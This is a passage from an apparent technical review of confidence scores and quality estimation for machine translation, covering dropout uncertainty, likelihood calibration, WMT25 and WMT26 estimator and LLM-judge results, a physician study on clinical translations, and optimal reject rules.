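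| Language pair | Likelihood score | D-TP | Similarity of dropout samples | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian–English | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Estonian–English | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Nepali–English | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Sinhala–English | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| English–Chinese | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| English–German | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

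D-TP did about as well as the stronger estimator on Estonian and German, but clearly worse on Romanian and Chinese. It beat the weaker estimator on all six pairs. For the two languages with the least training data, the similarity of the samples gave the highest correlation in the table. These results were impressive for 2020 because none of the confidence scores needed human ratings.

The Estonian row is good evidence that some of the disagreement between confidence and ratings comes from how confidence is computed. The likelihood score and D-TP were tested on the same translations, with the same ratings. Averaging over dropout runs, as D-TP does, raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.64, so the share of the variation in ratings that the score accounts for (the square of the correlation) rose from 24% to 41%, leaving 59% unexplained.

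Every method correlated poorly with human ratings for German, where the translations varied little in quality. The average rating was 85, and half of the translations were rated between 81 and 93. That 12-point range is smaller than the average difference between two raters of the same sentence, which was nearly 14 points. Averaging several ratings removes some of that noise, but a score that can separate bad translations from good ones can still correlate weakly with the ratings if hardly any translations are bad. Quality varied much more in Romanian, where half of the translations were rated between 50 and 92, and in Estonian, where half were rated between 41 and 89. These two pairs also had the highest correlations.

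The average spread of attention correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.38 for Romanian and 0.05 for German. Some individual parts of the attention mechanism did much better, but finding them required human ratings, which removed the approach's main advantage.

The variance of the likelihood across dropout runs also did poorly, at 0.36 for Estonian. This variance is closer than D-TP to a pure measure of epistemic uncertainty, since it depends only on how much the networks' probabilities for a translation differ, not on how high they are. Much of D-TP's success must therefore come from the probability itself, which dropout makes less erratic.

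### Two translations with the same likelihood

One of the Estonian translations had an average rating of 62 and a likelihood score of −0.50. Another had a rating of 1 and a score of −0.48, so the system was slightly more confident in the translation that raters considered worthless.

The average doesn't show which words the model was unsure of. Four words with probabilities of 0.6 each get almost exactly the same likelihood score as three words at 0.95 and one at 0.15. In the bad translation, the system gave very high probabilities to common grammatical words and low ones to the words that carried the meaning. Readers forgive an odd preposition more easily than a wrong noun. Fomicheva and colleagues therefore tried the standard deviation of the word log-probabilities as a score. It did slightly better than D-TP for German, but no better than the likelihood score for Estonian.

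Dropout can also expose a bad translation. The system translated an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch and kapenta in Lake Tanganyika as "There is a silver thread and candle from Tanzeri." Under dropout, the candle became a penny in one sample and a carpenter in another, and a third sample read "The puzzle is being caught in the chicken's gavel and the coffin." A well-translated sentence about a split between internal and external viewpoints changed much less, mostly by swapping "split" for "gap". The system had no settled translation of the fishing sentence, even though its output was fluent English.

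The study also compared test sentences from the Estonian system's usual sources with unfamiliar text, the 500 Wikipedia sentences that differed most from the training data as measured by the network's internal representations. The average likelihood score barely changed, from −0.440 to −0.445, while D-TP fell from −0.592 to −0.685, far more than chance would explain. This shows that dropout can detect a change of subject that a score from a single set of weights misses. It also shows that even people who want confidence to predict ratings expect it to fall on unfamiliar text. The comparison involved no ratings, so it doesn't show that the unfamiliar sentences were translated worse.

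### Better translations don't guarantee better confidence

If models that translate well also estimate the quality of their own output well, improving the translations should improve the confidence scores. Fomicheva and colleagues tested this by producing several versions of the Estonian translations and collecting new ratings for 400 sentences from each version.

Ordinary beam search gave an average rating of 59 and a correlation of 0.48 between likelihood and ratings. Sampling, which picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, gave much worse translations, with an average rating of 42, but a higher correlation of 0.53. An ensemble of four separately trained networks had the highest average rating, 61, and the highest correlation, 0.54.

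The advantage of sampling might be luck. With 400 sentences, a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 is weak evidence. Sampling probably also produces a wider range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get. But the 17-point drop in the ratings is far too large to be noise, and the correlation didn't drop with it.

This was clearer with longer training. The team trained an Estonian system for 60 passes through the data and measured quality after each one with Meteor, the automatic measure they had used to compare dropout samples. Quality levelled off, but the correlation between likelihood and quality kept falling. Once a network predicts most of its training words correctly, it can still reduce its training error by giving those words higher probabilities, so ordinary training encourages growing confidence. A developer who monitors only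 translation quality won't notice the problem.

The 2020 premise is a fair description of the systems in the study, where correlations ranged from modest to fairly strong, but good translation did not guarantee agreement with ratings. Agreement depended on the formula, the search procedure and when the developers stopped training. For someone who thinks confidence should predict ratings, the obvious next step is to train the system until it does.

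### Training the agreement in

Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, calibrated likelihood to translation quality to get both better translations and better confidence scores. Researchers had known for years that searching more thoroughly for the most probable translation can make the output worse. If likelihood rose and fell with quality, the search would find good translations and the likelihood would indicate how good they were.

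"Calibration" here means only a high correlation between likelihood and quality, not the stricter match between stated confidence and success rate.

Wu and colleagues took their quality scores from CometKiwi, a family of models trained to estimate translation quality. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 16 different translations of each source sentence, though the method also worked when the system being trained wrote them itself. The largest CometKiwi model scored each translation, and the system being trained computed its own log-likelihood for each. Training then adjusted the system's weights to raise the Pearson correlation between the scores and the log-likelihoods.

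If the *k* translations of *x* have log-likelihoods $z_i = \log p(y_i \mid x)$ and CometKiwi scores $q_i$, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$L_{\text{Pearson}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{z_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z}\cdot\frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the *k* translations. The sum is the correlation, and the minus sign means that a higher correlation gives a lower loss.

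In an invented example, a system assigns four translations log-likelihoods of −4, −6, −8 and −10, and CometKiwi scores them 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The system gives a higher probability to the translation that scores 0.6 than to the one that scores 0.9. The correlation between the log-likelihoods and the scores is 0.28, so the loss is −0.28. A training step would make the translations scoring 0.9 and 0.8 more probable and the other two less probable.

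Correlation constrains only the relative likelihoods, so the system could satisfy this loss while giving all 16 translations a tiny probability. To prevent that, Wu and colleagues added a second term, ordinary training on the highest-scoring translation of the 16:

$$L = L_{\text{Pearson}} + L_{\text{fine-tuning}}$$

The method worked with about 2,000 English sentences per target language. The team applied it to Tower and ALMA, two families of language models that other groups had specialised for translation.

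The translations improved by every automatic measure the team tried. Most of these measures belong to the same family as CometKiwi, so a system trained on CometKiwi scores might have learned to score well on them without translating better. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) similarly warns that automatic rankings may favour systems that use quality estimation to choose among candidate translations. Two checks indicate that the improvement was real. Wu and colleagues trained on one measure and tested on others, and the gains carried over. They also asked bilingual annotators to score 200 English–Chinese translations from each of two systems on a scale from 0 to 6, without telling them which system had produced each one. The average was 4.77 for a strong Tower model and 5.49 for the calibrated version, which was rated higher in 106 comparisons and lower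 in 32. For Russian the averages were 4.79 and 5.21.

The team tested confidence on about 1,000 English–German translations and as many English–Russian ones, which expert translators had rated by counting errors. They ranked the translations by the likelihood each system gave them and compared this ranking with the experts' ratings. Ordinary training on the best of the sampled translations raised the rank correlation for German from about 0.515 to 0.54. Increasing the Tower model's size from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters improved its translations but barely changed the correlation. Calibration raised the correlation much further. The calibrated 13-billion-parameter model's likelihoods agreed with the experts' ratings better than scores from the 2022 version of CometKiwi did.

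The researchers concluded that a system that translates well should also be able to recognize a good translation. Their results support the weaker claim that a system can learn both skills together, but only if it is trained for both. The larger model translated better but was no better at judging translations, as one would expect from the Estonian experiments.

Beating CometKiwi is also less surprising than it sounds, because the version that lost was older and smaller than the one that supplied the training scores. Wu and colleagues used no human ratings themselves, but CometKiwi was trained on human ratings, so those ratings influenced their system indirectly through CometKiwi's scores.

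### UvA-MT at WMT25

WMT25 was a much harder test of the method. In *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, Wu and Monz (2025) chose Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, because it covers more languages than Tower. They calibrated it on the source texts of the WMT25 translation test, again using 16 GPT-4o-mini translations of each text and scores from the largest CometKiwi model. They had no reference translations or human ratings for these texts, but calibration did expose the model to the test material in advance.

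UvA-MT's score for a translation was its average log-likelihood per token (a token is a word or part of one). Lavie and colleagues report the results below, averaged over the 14 language pairs with reference translations. The source-only baseline predicts quality from the source text alone. MetricX-25 also started from Gemma 3 12B, but its developers trained it on human ratings. The last column covers a smaller set of translation systems.

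| Scorer | Segment level | System level | System level, selected systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| UvA-MT | 0.464 | 0.466 | 0.374 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.484 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Source-only baseline | 0.193 | 0.509 | 0.495 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.711 | 0.756 |

The segment-level figure is the share of pairs that a scorer orders correctly, counting ties. The source-only baseline gives every translation of a text the same score, so it always predicts a tie, and its 0.193 suggests that annotators rated about a fifth of the pairs equally. Random ordering would get roughly half of the rest right, or about 0.40 of all pairs. UvA-MT did somewhat better than that and slightly worse than CometKiwi. This is a weak result, because the Pearson loss trains a model specifically to order several translations of one text.

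The system-level result is worse. The source-only baseline has no information about which system is better, so its 0.509 is close to chance. UvA-MT scored lower, at 0.466, which suggests that something pushed the model towards the wrong systems. MetricX-25 shows that the base model wasn't the obstacle.

### A model that overrates its own output

Wu and Monz expected problems before the official results came out, because in preliminary tests the model gave much higher scores to its own translations than to those of other systems. The model was also entered in the translation contest, which *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT25 General Translation Shared Task* (2025) covers, so its own translations were among those it scored.

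This bias follows almost directly from how the system generates translations. Beam search looks for the translation with the highest likelihood. If it succeeds, no other translation of that text can have a higher likelihood, even a much better one by a human professional. Beam search is only approximate, and an average per token isn't quite the quantity it maximises, but the system's own output should still rank at or near the top almost every time. Wu and Monz compare this with the finding that language models acting as judges tend to favour their own text. The earlier tests with Tower did not reveal the problem because they contained none of the model's own translations.

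The diagnosis is plausible, though the paper reports only indications of it that couldn't be confirmed. With about 20 translation systems per language pair, there are 190 pairs of systems, and each system appears in 19 of them. Suppose all 19 of UvA-MT's pairs were ranked wrongly, which would require annotators to rate its translations below every other system's. The model's accuracy on the remaining 171 pairs would then be 0.466 × 190 / 171, or about 0.52. Even on this extreme assumption, overrating its own output would explain why the model did worse than a coin toss but not why it failed to do much better than one.

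Another analysis by Lavie and colleagues counts against the diagnosis more directly. To exclude translation systems whose developers may have tuned them to automatic measures, they repeated the system-level test on a selection of mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 both improved, but UvA-MT fell from 0.466 to 0.374, the largest drop of any scorer.

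The organisers don't list the systems they removed, but UvA-MT's own translator should be one of them, since its developers had trained it on CometKiwi scores. If so, the model did even worse without its own translations, which it might have overrated. Copying CometKiwi's mistakes can't be the whole explanation either, because CometKiwi's result improved.

A broader version of the diagnosis might still be right, though nobody has tested it. Likelihood measures how closely a text resembles what the model would have written, so the model may favour translations that resemble its own, not only those it produced. A stronger system might choose an apt but unexpected phrase, and Gemma 3 12B would give it a low probability. Training on GPT-4o-mini's best translations might also have taught Gemma to prefer that model's style. This would explain why the score ranks good systems below mediocre ones.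 It is also compatible with UvA-MT's better results at spotting very bad translations, which resemble nothing the model would write.

### Whose assessment is it?

Most of the translations that UvA-MT scored at WMT25, and all of those in the offline test of confidence, came from other systems, so the calibrated model was acting as an outside quality estimator based on likelihood. A translation service would need to know how well a model's likelihood ranks the model's own translations of different texts. The 2020 study measured this, but neither of the newer tests did.

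The gap matters because a model might overrate its own work without harm in that setting. If it overrates all its translations by the same amount, their order stays the same, and a service that compares only those translations with one another will reject the same ones. The bias becomes a problem when the model has to choose between its own output and someone else's. A researcher could begin to fill the gap with the calibrated Tower model and the human scores that Wu and colleagues released. The Chinese scores would be of limited use, though, because 137 of the 200 calibrated translations got full marks.

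Calibrated likelihood is still self-assessment in the sense that it comes from the system that wrote the translation and helps determine what that system writes, which isn't true of a separate estimator's score. But training on CometKiwi's scores has shaped the system's confidence. Suppose CometKiwi tends to miss wrong dates in otherwise fluent sentences. A system trained on its scores may become both more likely to produce such sentences and more confident in them. If the service then uses CometKiwi as a second check, the check will tend to miss the same errors. A likelihood that had never depended on CometKiwi might catch them.

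It is less clear how calibration affects the rise in uncertainty that Xiao and colleagues cared about, which occurs when a system meets something it hasn't learned. Wu and colleagues report no test on unfamiliar input, and the two parts of their loss could have different effects. The Pearson part compares translations of one sentence only with each other. If the system gives low likelihoods to all 16 translations of an unfamiliar sentence, raising or lowering them all by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. So this part doesn't directly reward either confidence or caution on unfamiliar sentences.

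The fine-tuning is more worrying because it raises the probability of the best of the 16 translations even when the best is bad. The WMT25 languages included Maasai and Bhojpuri, which many translation systems handled poorly. If GPT-4o-mini produced 16 bad Maasai translations of a paragraph, training would still have pushed the model to be more confident in the least bad one.

UvA-MT's confidence score may also have had little sensitivity to unfamiliar text for calibration to remove. It was plain likelihood from a single set of weights, and in the 2020 domain-shift test that kind of score barely reacted to unfamiliar text. The difference became clear only after averaging over dropout runs. Running the same test on a model before and after calibration, with and without dropout, would show whether training it to agree with ratings makes its confidence a worse signal of what it hasn't learned.

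## The case for leaving rejection to a separate estimator

A service that doesn't want to change its translation system's confidence can have a second model decide which translations to withhold. If the aim is to withhold translations that people would judge bad, the direct way is to train that model on people's judgements.

The argument is most persuasive for mistakes that don't show up in a system's probabilities. WMT25 asked for Serbian in Cyrillic script, but some systems wrote it in Latin script. Some answered a request for Egyptian Arabic with Modern Standard Arabic. A system that has learned to write Serbian in Latin script may give every word a high probability, and its samples under dropout may all agree, so no calculation on those numbers would reveal the mistake. A human rater would notice it at once, and a model trained on raters' scores could learn to penalise it.

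An estimator also gets far more training in telling bad translations from good ones. It learns from machine translations of every quality, each with a quality score, whereas a translation system learns mostly from human translations, nearly all of which are acceptable.

### How an estimator learns from ratings

Zouhar, Züfle and colleagues (2025), in *Early-Exit and Instant Confidence Translation Quality Estimation*, describe an estimator as a function *f* that takes a source text *s* and a translation *t* and returns a score. Training adjusts the function to reduce the average squared gap between its scores and the human ratings *y*:

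$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(y_i - f(s_i, t_i)\bigr)^2$$

CometKiwi belongs to the COMET family, in which a network pretrained on many languages turns the source and the translation into lists of numbers, and a small network on top combines them into a score. According to Lavie and colleagues, the 2022 CometKiwi learned from ratings that WMT collected between 2017 and 2019 and from a corpus that Fomicheva's group assembled.

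MetricX-25 is larger and was trained on more ratings, taken from WMT data from 2015 to 2023. The first stage of training used scores on the 0-to-100 scale, adjusted for each rater's scoring habits. The second mixed raw scores with MQM error counts, all converted to a 0-to-25 scale. Each training example is labeled with its rating type, so the same model can predict either type.

Squared error has a consequence for rejection. Suppose a group of translations look alike to the estimator, so that it must give them all the same score *c*. If *Y* is the rating of a translation drawn from the group, the expected loss is

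$$E\bigl[(Y-c)^2\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \bigl(E[Y]-c\bigr)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on *c*, so the best score is the group's average rating. If three quarters of the group deserve 90 and a quarter deserve 10, the estimator should give them all 70, a rating no one would give any of them. A service that withholds everything below 60 would then publish the whole group, including the quarter that readers would find useless, even though the estimator had worked exactly as trained.

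### Estimators and model judges at WMT25

WMT25 compared trained estimators with general-purpose language models that the organisers or contestants had asked for a score. The table shows results for the 14 language pairs that had reference translations. Only chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with the reference, used those references.

| Scorer | How it works | Segment level | System level |
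|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | trained on ratings | 0.484 | 0.526 |
| MetricX-25-QE | trained on ratings | 0.524 | 0.681 |
| Translation-only baseline | trained on ratings, ignores the source | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GEMBA-v2 | prompts GPT-4.1 mini | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.1 | organisers' prompt | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | organisers' prompt | 0.352 | 0.833 |
| chrF | compares with the reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |

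At the system level, the strong language models easily beat the trained estimators, even though the organisers gave the language models no rated examples. At the segment level, which is closer to what a rejecter has to do, MetricX-25-QE beat most of the models but lost to chrF. Lavie and colleagues found that result surprising and could not fully explain it, but they point to the deliberately difficult source texts, the paragraph-length segments and the wider range of languages.

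CometKiwi's result is a bigger problem for the third view. The translation-only baseline outperformed CometKiwi at both levels, even though it never receives the source and so can't assess whether a translation is faithful. Much of what an estimator learns from ratings may therefore be what good output generally looks like, which helps it catch garbled text but not a wrong date in a fluent sentence.

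Claude 4's low segment score is probably due to ties. Language models tend to give round numbers, and a model that gives 85 to half of the translations of a paragraph leaves many pairs tied. The segment measure can treat a small difference in scores as a tie, but it can't break a tie. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.176 at the segment level, close to the 0.193 that a scorer gets for tying every pair, but a respectable 0.730 at the system level, where averaging over many segments makes up for coarse scores.

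Another WMT25 analysis comes closer to a real decision to reject. The organisers counted a translation as catastrophic if an annotator gave it fewer than 10 points, and tested how well each scorer identified these translations. They measured this with F1 scores, which are high only if a scorer flags most of the catastrophic translations and few others. They used the best cut-off for each scorer, which a real service wouldn't know in advance.

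| Scorer | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 78% | 86% | 46% |
| Claude 4 | 61% | 73% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 74% | 54% |
| CometKiwi (2022) | 58% | 55% | 41% |
| MetricX-25-QE | 45% | 51% | 45% |
| Source-only baseline | 18% | 8% | 26% |

A separate estimator should have done especially well on Serbian, but the two trained estimators did far worse than a second person and much worse than UvA-MT's likelihoods, which scored 69%. This is probably because an estimator learns from ratings only about the mistakes that the rated systems made, and older systems seldom wrote Serbian in the wrong script. Claude 4's coarse scores did no harm here, because finding the worst translations doesn't require fine distinctions among the good ones.

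### Results from 2026

By October 2026 the language models led at the segment level as well. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's translation models, reproduces results from that month's WMT26 findings for eight language pairs. Without using references, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 at the segment level and 0.924 at the system level, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same. COMET-22, a trained scorer that does use references, scored 0.610 and 0.862, and CometKiwi scored 0.426 and 0.724. The segment-level measure is new, a correlation between differences in score, so these figures can't be compared with those from 2025.

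However, an entry based on Llama 3.3 70B, an older language model, scored only 0.510 at the segment level, below chrF's 0.601. The comparison also doesn't show how the best trained estimators of 2026 would have done, because it includes no version of MetricX and CometKiwi was four years old by then.

Tencent's team built TransRubric, a judge that has a language model list a translation's errors and their severity before scoring it. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, it reached 0.744 at the segment level, a small gain over asking the same model directly. By contrast, Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, kept their WMT26 entry as cheap as they could. They turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning and had it score up to 20 segments at a time, without asking it to find errors or justify the score. Scoring the whole test set took about 68 million input tokens and 11 million output tokens.

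These results partly support the third view. A judge separate from the translation system can be very good, but the best ones are no longer models trained on translation ratings.

### Scarce ratings and unfamiliar text

Translation has a conference that collects ratings every year, which is unusual. A company whose model drafts insurance letters has no equivalent of the nine years of scores used to train MetricX-25, and would have to pay people to rate letters before it could train an estimator. Even within translation, Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026) argues in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems* that a change of subject harms estimators more than translation systems, because estimators depend on scarce annotated data. An estimator that misjudges medical or legal text sends good translations to human reviewers, which raises costs.

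Language models are now a fairly good answer to the shortage of ratings. A model judge needs ratings only to check that it works and to choose a cut-off. A few hundred may be enough, but someone still has to supply them. Garland and Berger wanted to test their judge on Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They treated 1,000 segments as error-free and damaged another 1,000 by dropping and adding words, changing punctuation and inserting bits of the source text. They admit that this was far from a real set of rated translations. A judge that detects randomly dropped words may still miss a fluent mistranslation.

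Using one cut-off for several languages also causes problems. Lavie and colleagues warn that trained scorers tend to learn the typical quality of each language in their training data, and so are likely to mark down any translation into a language that systems usually handle badly. *XQ-MEval* (2026), a dataset of translations matched for quality across languages, provides evidence of this bias in nine automatic scorers. If an estimator scores Estonian 10 points lower than equally good German, a service with one cut-off for both will withhold good Estonian and publish bad German. Adjusting the scores for each language, as *XQ-MEval* recommends, would help, provided that somebody has measured the bias in those languages.

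Even a cut-off that works this year may not work next year. WMT (2026) introduced a task that asks whether a translation is fit to publish without further human work. A translation counts as error-free if annotators gave it at least 85 and marked no errors, but the organisers caution against applying the same 85 to scores from other annotation schemes. Garland and Berger had only older ratings to tune on and couldn't know whether the new scheme would shift the best cut-off, so they preferred a judge whose accuracy barely changed with the cut-off to one that did slightly better at a single point. The same preference makes sense for anyone who has to choose a cut-off before seeing the text it will apply to.

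### Systems tuned against an estimator

An estimator becomes less reliable when developers use it to improve the systems it scores. Suppose a system writes two candidate translations, which people would rate 80 and 60, and the estimator scores them 78 and 83. If the system outputs the candidate with the higher score, the reader gets the worse translation with a score of 83. Picking the highest-scoring of many candidates favours translations that the estimator overrates. Training a system on the estimator's scores can have the same effect.

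WMT25's second system-level test offers some evidence that this happens. It left out the systems that developers had probably tuned to automatic measures, and agreement with human ratings rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and from 0.681 to 0.747 for MetricX-25-QE. Agreement for GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 changed by less than 0.01. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any measure used in training it.

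The removed systems may have differed from the rest in other ways, so tuning may not explain all of the change. The translation-only baseline gained more than any other scorer, 0.112, but probably few developers had tuned their systems to a measure that ignores the source. Like COMET and MetricX, the baseline was trained on WMT ratings, so more plausibly, tuned systems exploit biases that all these estimators acquired from similar data. If so, a service can't protect itself just by training on CometKiwi and rejecting with MetricX. A general-purpose language model would be a safer check, at least until developers start tuning their systems to score well with language models.

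### An estimator's confidence in its own score

An estimator can be wrong about a translation, so it would help to know how far to trust each score. A predicted rating of 85 deserves more trust if the estimator is usually within 5 points on such text than if it is often out by 30. Researchers have tried to measure this reliability since 2021, when Glushkova and colleagues applied Monte Carlo dropout to COMET. They ran the estimator up to 100 times per translation and used the spread of its scores as a measure of its uncertainty. Zerva and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to predict the estimator's error.

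Zouhar and colleagues got both numbers from one model, which they called Instant Confidence COMET. It outputs a predicted rating $\hat{y}$ and a predicted error $\hat{e}$, and its training loss for each translation is

$$L = (y-\hat{y})^2 + \beta\,\bigl(|y-\hat{y}|-\hat{e}\bigr)^2$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much the second task counts. During training, the second term changes only $\hat{e}$, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss by making its ratings wrong in a predictable way.

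The team trained all the methods on WMT ratings from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on 116,000 segments from 2023. The table shows Pearson correlations.

| Method | Cost | Predicted and human ratings | Predicted and actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary COMET | 1× | 0.327 | – |
| Instant Confidence (β = 0.7) | 1× | 0.326 | 0.228 |
| Second model predicts the error | 2× | 0.327 | 0.216 |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 100× | 0.281 | 0.333 |

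Instant Confidence adds almost no computation and leaves the quality scores as good as before, but its correlation of 0.228 with the errors accounts for only about 5% of their variation. Dropout predicts errors better, but it makes the quality scores worse and needs 100 runs per translation, which is more than most services would accept.

A service could use the two numbers for rejection by converting the expected error into a standard deviation. If errors are normally distributed, that means multiplying by $\sqrt{\pi/2}$, or about 1.25. A translation with a predicted rating of 85 and an expected error of 8 then has about a 7% chance of deserving a rating below 70. With an expected error of 20, the chance is about 27%, and the service might want a person to review the translation. These figures assume the expected errors are right, but at present the expected errors are only rough guesses.

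The dispute between Xiao's group and Fomicheva's also applies to a quality estimator's confidence in its own scores, and Zouhar and colleagues need both kinds of confidence. Instant Confidence predicts how far its score is from a human rating. Their other model, Early-Exit COMET, produces a provisional score after each of its 24 layers and predicts how far that score is from its own final one. This second prediction doesn't involve human ratings, and shouldn't, because its only purpose is to decide whether to stop computing early. Stopping early halves the computation and lowers the correlation with human ratings only from 0.309 to 0.292. But the predicted distance from the final score would be the wrong basis for deciding whether to call a human reviewer, because that distance can be small even when the final score is wrong about the translation.

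### Physicians and discharge instructions

All these results compare scores with ratings. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tests whether an estimator helps people make decisions. Google Translate translated 28 sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions into Chinese. For each translation, 65 physicians who knew no Chinese said whether they would give it to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

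Every physician first decided without help, then reviewed the same sentences with one of two randomly assigned aids. Thirty got a COMET estimator's rating in words: the translation kept the meaning, kept most of it, or lost significant parts. The other 35 got a backtranslation, Google Translate's rendering of its own Chinese back into English. Bilingual physicians had already judged which translations were adequate and how dangerous the faulty ones were.

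The main measure was accuracy weighted by confidence. A correct decision adds the stated confidence divided by 5, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. The average, expressed as a percentage, can range from −100 to 100. It rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the estimator, a difference expected by chance about 3% of the time. It went from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation, which is no real change. No group repeated the task without an aid, so some of the estimator group's gain could have come from practice, but the backtranslation group had the same practice and hardly improved.

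Physicians were better at withholding dangerous translations with backtranslation than with the estimator. One sentence told the patient to take two antibiotics, doxycycline and Keflex, and its translation carried a high clinical risk. Of the physicians using backtranslation, 94% rightly withheld it, compared with 53% of those using the estimator. For "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", the figures were 91% and 37%. The estimator group's advantage came from being more willing to hand over adequate translations, rather than from the better rejection of bad ones that the third view promises.

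The estimator's mistakes explain much of this. Nine of the 28 translations posed at least a moderate clinical risk. The estimator put only two of them in its lowest category, and physicians saw two others marked as fully keeping the meaning. Mehandru and colleagues set the category boundaries using 125 sentences from simulated medical conversations, labelled by one bilingual physician. The middle category covered only scores from 0.072 to 0.101 on a scale from −1 to 1, so a small shift in scores between conversations and discharge notes could have moved many sentences into the wrong category.

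The estimator dates from 2021, and 2026 model judges would probably do better. The sample was also unusually hard. An earlier evaluation of Google Translate on discharge instructions found a risk of significant harm in 8% of Chinese sentences, compared with nearly a third in this sample. In ordinary use, a physician would see far more adequate translations, and the estimator did help with those. But showing the physician one dangerous translation would matter more than withholding many good ones.

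The backtranslations that helped physicians catch the dangerous errors came from Google Translate, which had also made the errors. A backtranslation isn't a confidence score, and a physician had to read it and notice that something was off. Still, Google Translate's output contained evidence of its mistakes that the separate estimator missed. The study didn't show anyone the system's own confidence, so we can't tell from it whether a score computed from that system would have worked as well.

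## What a decision to reject needs from a score

The physicians deciding whether to hand over a translated discharge instruction had to weigh the harm a wrong instruction might do to the patient against the work of finding an interpreter. A translation service that rejects output has the same problem on a larger scale. The standard solution is the best possible rejection rule, described in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) by Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters.

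### Expected loss and the cost of rejecting

Suppose a publisher pays a translator €4 to check a sentence, and a bad translation that gets into print costs €50 in complaints and corrections. Printing an unchecked sentence with a 5% chance of being bad costs €2.50 on average, so the check isn't worth paying for. At a 10% chance, the average rises to €5, which is more than the check costs. The break-even probability is 4/50, or 8%.

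The general rule takes only a little algebra. Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss from keeping the output for input *x*, let *c* be the cost of rejecting it, and let $a(x)$ be 1 if the service keeps the output and 0 if it rejects it. The average cost over all inputs is

$$E\bigl[a(x)\,r(x) + (1-a(x))\,c\bigr] = c + E\bigl[a(x)\,(r(x)-c)\bigr]$$

The *c* on the right is the same whatever the service does, so the service should minimize the other term. It does this by keeping every output whose expected loss is at most *c*, the cost of rejecting an output, and rejecting the rest. When the expected loss is exactly *c*, keeping and rejecting are equally good.

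Chow treated answers as right or wrong and assigned every error the same loss. If that loss is 1 and the loss for rejecting an answer is *c*, the rule is to reject an answer when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*. Later work allows any loss function, and *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) gives the general version of the rule for language models that may decline to answer.

Translation needs the general version because some errors are far worse than others. A dosage instruction with a 2% chance of an error that costs €1,000 has an expected loss of €20, five times the price of a check. A blog post with a 60% chance of a clumsy phrase that costs €1 has an expected loss of 60 cents. A score that measured only the chance of an error would wrongly rank the blog post as the more important one to check.

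Many services can't measure the harm an error does, or can't compare it with the effort of a check. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, studied two alternatives. A service can fix the share of outputs it will keep and try to minimise their average loss, or it can fix a target for the average loss and try to keep as many outputs as possible. They proved that in both cases it is optimal to keep the outputs whose expected loss is below some threshold, which differs between the two cases, and to choose at random among any that tie at the threshold.

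A target for average loss does little to protect the reader who gets the worst output. Suppose five outputs have expected losses of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, and the target is 5. The service can keep all five, including the one with an expected loss of 11, because they average exactly 5.

### What counts as loss

The ideal score for rejection is a prediction of loss, or any other number that puts outputs in the same order. Whether such a score has to agree with human ratings depends on whether the ratings define the loss. If a publisher defines the loss as 100 minus the rating, the score has to predict ratings. But a law firm might translate thousands of emails for the sole purpose of finding the ones that mention a certain contract. The firm can use a translation that raters would give 30 if the contract's name is right, but not one they would give 85 with the name wrong.

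Xiao and colleagues' claim that confidence need not correlate with human judgement holds for the law firm but not for the publisher. In both cases, the score must predict something about the output. Information about the model's state helps with rejection only if it helps predict the loss.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, proved a version of this for retention curves that plot average loss. Take *n* outputs in order of confidence and compute the average loss of the first one, the first two, and so on up to all *n*. The area under the curve is roughly the mean of these averages. The output in place *j* contributes to every average from the *j*-th onwards, so its total weight is

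$$w_j = \frac{1}{j} + \frac{1}{j+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

With ten outputs, the first has a weight of 2.93 and the last a weight of 0.1. Since the weights fall from first to last, the area is smallest when the outputs with the lowest expected loss come first.

The uncertainty score should therefore use the same loss as the evaluation. Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, trained to predict the type of forest growing on a piece of land. They used three losses, computing an uncertainty score from each and grading the kept predictions by each. The matching score gave the best curve every time, and its advantage was largest when predictions counted only as right or wrong. They add that the theory assumes a good estimate of expected loss, and that a poor approximation of the model's uncertainty weakens the benefit.

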